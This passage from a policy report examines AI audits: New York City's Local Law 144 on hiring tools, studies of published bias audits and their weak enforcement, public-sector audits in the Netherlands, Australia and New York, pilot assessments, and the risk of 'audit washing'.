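### Competence, secrets and legal protection

An auditor of the ranking tool needs to understand statistics, software security, employment law and how recruiters work, and few people know all four. Desai similarly argues that an audit needs the skills of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms subcontract or form consortia to cover the gaps.

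A mixed team still needs one person who is responsible for the conclusion. Otherwise the statistician and the lawyer may each assume that the other checked whether the test data were representative. The report should name who did each part, so that a buyer can check whether the person who ran the bias tests had run such tests before.

An auditor who can't take notes on secret material will struggle to support a finding months later. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only a few members of the team read the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI tool summarise it for them. The tool may make mistakes, so someone should compare a sample of its summaries with the originals. The auditor could also keep notes in a sealed file on the developer's premises, which a supervisor could open in a dispute.

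A provider's terms of use may forbid testers from trying to break its software, and computer misuse laws may apply to those who succeed. An auditor can get permission in the contract, but a journalist or academic who tests the ranking tool from outside has no contract. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbors" that protect good-faith testers who follow established practice. They would keep the protection narrow so that victims still have someone to hold liable. For the ranking tool, it might cover a tester who sends made-up CVs and reports flaws privately first, but not one who downloads real applicants' data.

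### The case against compulsory outside audits

Cost is the most common objection to audits, and it is much stronger for small companies. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, while a €60,000 audit is 3% for a hiring-software company that earns €2 million. Desai, who wants more rules for auditors, warns against a process so expensive that smaller firms can't take part.

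Customers of the same provider could reduce the total cost by sharing one audit of its software. Suppose a full audit costs €60,000, of which €40,000 covers the software and €20,000 covers one customer's settings and staff. If 30 supermarket chains use the software, separate full audits would cost €1.8 million. One audit of the software and 30 short audits of the customers would cost €640,000.

Another worry is capture, in which the rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed the Illinois bill. They may have thought it sensible, or preferred an undemanding audit to something stricter. The bill's high revenue threshold at least makes it hard to use against small competitors.

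The evidence from Gujarat makes this a serious objection. Audits had been compulsory there for more than a decade, and plants paid for them even though the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. But the experiment showed that the same audit firms could report much more honestly when someone other than the plants chose, paid and checked them. This evidence is a good argument against copying the old Gujarat system, as Illinois partly has, but a weaker one against compulsory audits in general.

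Finally, there may not be enough competent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand the largest models have worked for the companies that build them. A cooling-off period that covers only a person's former employer would exclude fewer of them than a ban on auditing any company in the industry.

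A legal duty to audit would give firms a reason to train auditors, but suddenly requiring audits of every high-risk system could fill the market with superficial ones. If auditors are scarce, a regulator could instead pick a random fifth of hiring tools each year for a thorough audit with back-checks. Every provider would still have to prepare, because none would know in advance whether its tool would be chosen.

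## What audits have found and changed

Auditors of AI systems have clearly found real faults, but there is much less evidence about whether those faults were repaired, and very little about whether the people affected are better off. The most closely studied case is New York City, which has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023.

### What New York's law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers, not to the companies that sell them software. If the supermarket chain had shops in the city and the law covered its ranking tool, the chain would have to:

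- have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess

Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the chain wouldn't generally have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

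The audit consists mainly of impact ratios, which the auditor calculates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor doesn't have to test for career breaks. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

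For tools that score applicants, the rules compare how often each group scores above the median. An auditor who treated the ranking tool as a scoring tool could lawfully report the ratio of about 0.80 for the top half of applicants and leave out the 0.70 at the chain's real cut-off, which could make the tool look better than it is.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

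The ranking tool seems to be covered, because the chain rejects 30,000 applications a year on the score alone. If the chain instead showed recruiters every application and told them to give the score the same weight as experience and availability, it could say that the law didn't apply, even if busy recruiters simply followed the ranking. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

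Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to register it or explain it to anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls their discretion "unfettered".

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied the effect by having 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

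The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered or sent their notices only to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire graduates of one university, so it is weak evidence about employers such as supermarkets.

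Some employers responded by no longer using the software. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that did the same. Applicants benefit from this only if the process that replaces the software is fairer, and no law requires a bias audit of human recruiters.

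### What the published audits contain

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 were below the 0.80 benchmark. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A lawyer might well recommend withholding an audit, since a low ratio could help an applicant sue, while the fine for hiding it is small and unlikely.

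*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit its team could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier sample, in which 2.3% of ratios were low, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low and the ratios were independent, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance. The audits therefore often found something worth investigating, but the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

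Missing data make the results harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

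Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 27% of women (270 of 1,000), which gives a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 22.5% and the ratio 0.75. If the tool selected all 200, the ratio would be 1.31. Under assumptions this extreme, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80, compared with 28% under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

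Some audits had little to do with the software. A few used invented test data, and in at least one case the auditor's program generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will look fair in a large enough sample, whatever the tool does. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, and readers often couldn't tell whether an audit included any data from the employer that published it.

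Even so, some companies made sweeping claims. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Tools are also difficult to follow over time. Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that future laws require employers to send audits to the regulator for publication in one place, and to keep old versions available. Each audit should also identify the version of the tool. These changes would cost little and would at least let outsiders see whether a better result followed a bad one.

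### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

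The Comptroller's staff also phoned the city's helpline to make test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is weak reassurance from an agency that relied on complaints and didn't receive most of the test ones. It agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits, so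 stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

Weak enforcement can make it cheaper for an employer to risk a fine than to comply. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible fine at $547,500 for a year of daily violations. If the chance of being caught were 1% a year, the expected fine would be about $5,500, which is probably less than the cost of the audit and the legal risk of publishing it.

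### What changed in 2026

The law itself seems unchanged. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned consumer rules on hidden fees and subscriptions, but none on hiring tools. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the rules for private employers.

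Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it also has more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws. But the department's best-known work so far has been on prices and subscriptions, and it isn't clear that it has applied the new approach to Local Law 144.

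### Audits of public bodies

National and state audit offices can usually demand documents and interviews, which New York's job seekers and researchers can't. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Three met all its basic requirements. Shortcomings in the other six left risks such as undetected bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Nine systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the six failures show that the problem wasn't confined to one office.

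In 2024 the same court asked 70 Dutch public bodies about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only about 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms. In 2025 Australia's national audit office reported that the country's tax office hadn't completed data ethics assessments for about three quarters of the AI models it was using.

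New York State's Comptroller audited four state agencies in 2025 that used AI for purposes including monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the Comptroller found too little central guidance and oversight.

Most of these findings concern missing safeguards. A missing risk assessment is a real fault, but the presence or absence of one doesn't show whether a system has treated anyone unfairly. The NAO catalogue provides a method for such audits but no results.

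New York City is one of the few places where an auditor has returned to check whether its recommendations were followed. In 2023 the Comptroller found that the city had no effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that a follow-up published in August 2026 found the recommendations only partially implemented. The city said it had documented a record number of algorithmic tools that March. But it still relied on agencies to report their own, so an agency that forgot a tool, or didn't think it counted, could leave it off the list. This is slow progress for three and a half years, but outsiders would not have known about it without the follow-up.

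### The Carnegie Mellon pilots

The two pilots by Kim and colleagues show in more detail what an assessor can find through interviews. The first used four interviews to examine the tool for tagging business documents. Nobody had properly consulted the staff meant to use it, and they received it badly in testing. The company had abandoned the tool without deploying it before the assessors arrived, so the assessment couldn't have affected that decision.

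The second pilot, with seven interviews, covered the tool for allocating housing assistance while it was still being tested. One user wanted to know how the model affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

Kim and colleagues concluded from these pilots that systems should be assessed early, but they don't report whether either organisation changed anything as a result.

They also showed the framework to six experts, three from financial services, two from a car company and one from a non-profit organisation. The experts mostly found it thorough and easy to learn. Some thought that assessors' judgements could be inconsistent, and one said that the resulting errors could be "quite severe". Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment, because internal teams know the business better. The researchers found the experts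 through their own contacts and referrals, and the experts gave these opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

Kim and colleagues call all this evidence "exploratory". They looked back at two existing systems to learn whether the method was usable and could find meaningful problems, and they collected no data on outcomes. They designed the grading matrix partly from interviews about the first tool and then applied it to that same tool, so it isn't surprising that the matrix picked up the tool's faults. They say that showing the framework works would require a randomised study lasting several years, in which organisations that acted on the recommendations improved their systems more than organisations using other methods.

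### Costs, and failures after approval

Reliable figures on cost are scarce. Brundage and colleagues give only estimated prices for audits of leading AI developers. Kim and colleagues report no prices, but their interviewees suggested saving time by replacing some interviews with emails and not asking people about stages they knew little about. However, emails would give staff more time to polish their answers.

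Weak reporting shifts some of the work to the reader. Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours finding, copying and cleaning 44 reports. If the total was 300 hours, each report took almost seven hours, which few job applicants could be expected to spend.

Systems can also fail after an official approval. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed Cruise to run paid driverless taxis around the clock in San Francisco. In October one of the company's cars struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The software misclassified the collision and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. A permit isn't a full audit, but the case shows that a system that has performed acceptably in ordinary traffic can fail in a rare situation.

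Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the design, and important officials at the American regulator didn't know this when it certified the aircraft in 2017. The software wasn't AI, but an auditor who approves version 4.3 of the ranking tool faces the same problem if the provider quietly changes how it works.

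A comparable failure in hiring would be much harder to notice, because nobody investigates a rejected application as they would a crash. Many published audits also don't identify the version of the tool, so an outsider often couldn't tell whether the auditor had tested the version that failed.

### Whether audits only reassure

Critics call the worst outcome "audit washing", in which a company pays for an undemanding audit, announces that its product is fair, and uses the result to deflect criticism without changing the product. Kim and colleagues worry about a similar problem, "performative compliance", in their own framework. An undemanding audit could be worse than none if it persuades a buyer to stop asking questions or a regulator to look elsewhere.

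New York's record supports part of this charge. Random test data and claims of freedom from "any biases" are empty reassurance, and the law allowed some of the weakest practices. The record does not show whether the audits also made discrimination worse. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Defenders of auditing can reply that a published table of ratios is a poor example of what audits can do, because an auditor can measure outcomes, inspect the system and return to check the repairs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

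An early audit found high error rates for darker-skinned women in three companies' commercial face-analysis systems. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the systems again, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't named had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. This comparison is good evidence that a public audit can get a fault fixed, though it isn't a randomised experiment.

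Those auditors also had no inside access. They measured something specific, named the companies and repeated the measurement later, which seems to have mattered more than seeing the code would have. Access would matter more for the ranking tool, because outsiders can't easily see whom it rejects.

More accurate face analysis can make surveillance more effective, so better error rates don't necessarily make people better off. The pollution audits in Gujarat provide stronger evidence that audits can improve outcomes, because factories there polluted less under the new system. No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI.

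Researchers could feasibly test directly whether audits in hiring help applicants. They could send matched pairs of made-up applications to a large group of employers, arrange thorough audits for a random half, and send applications again a year later. If the gap in callbacks between paired applications narrowed more at the audited employers, the audits would have helped applicants as well as finding faults.
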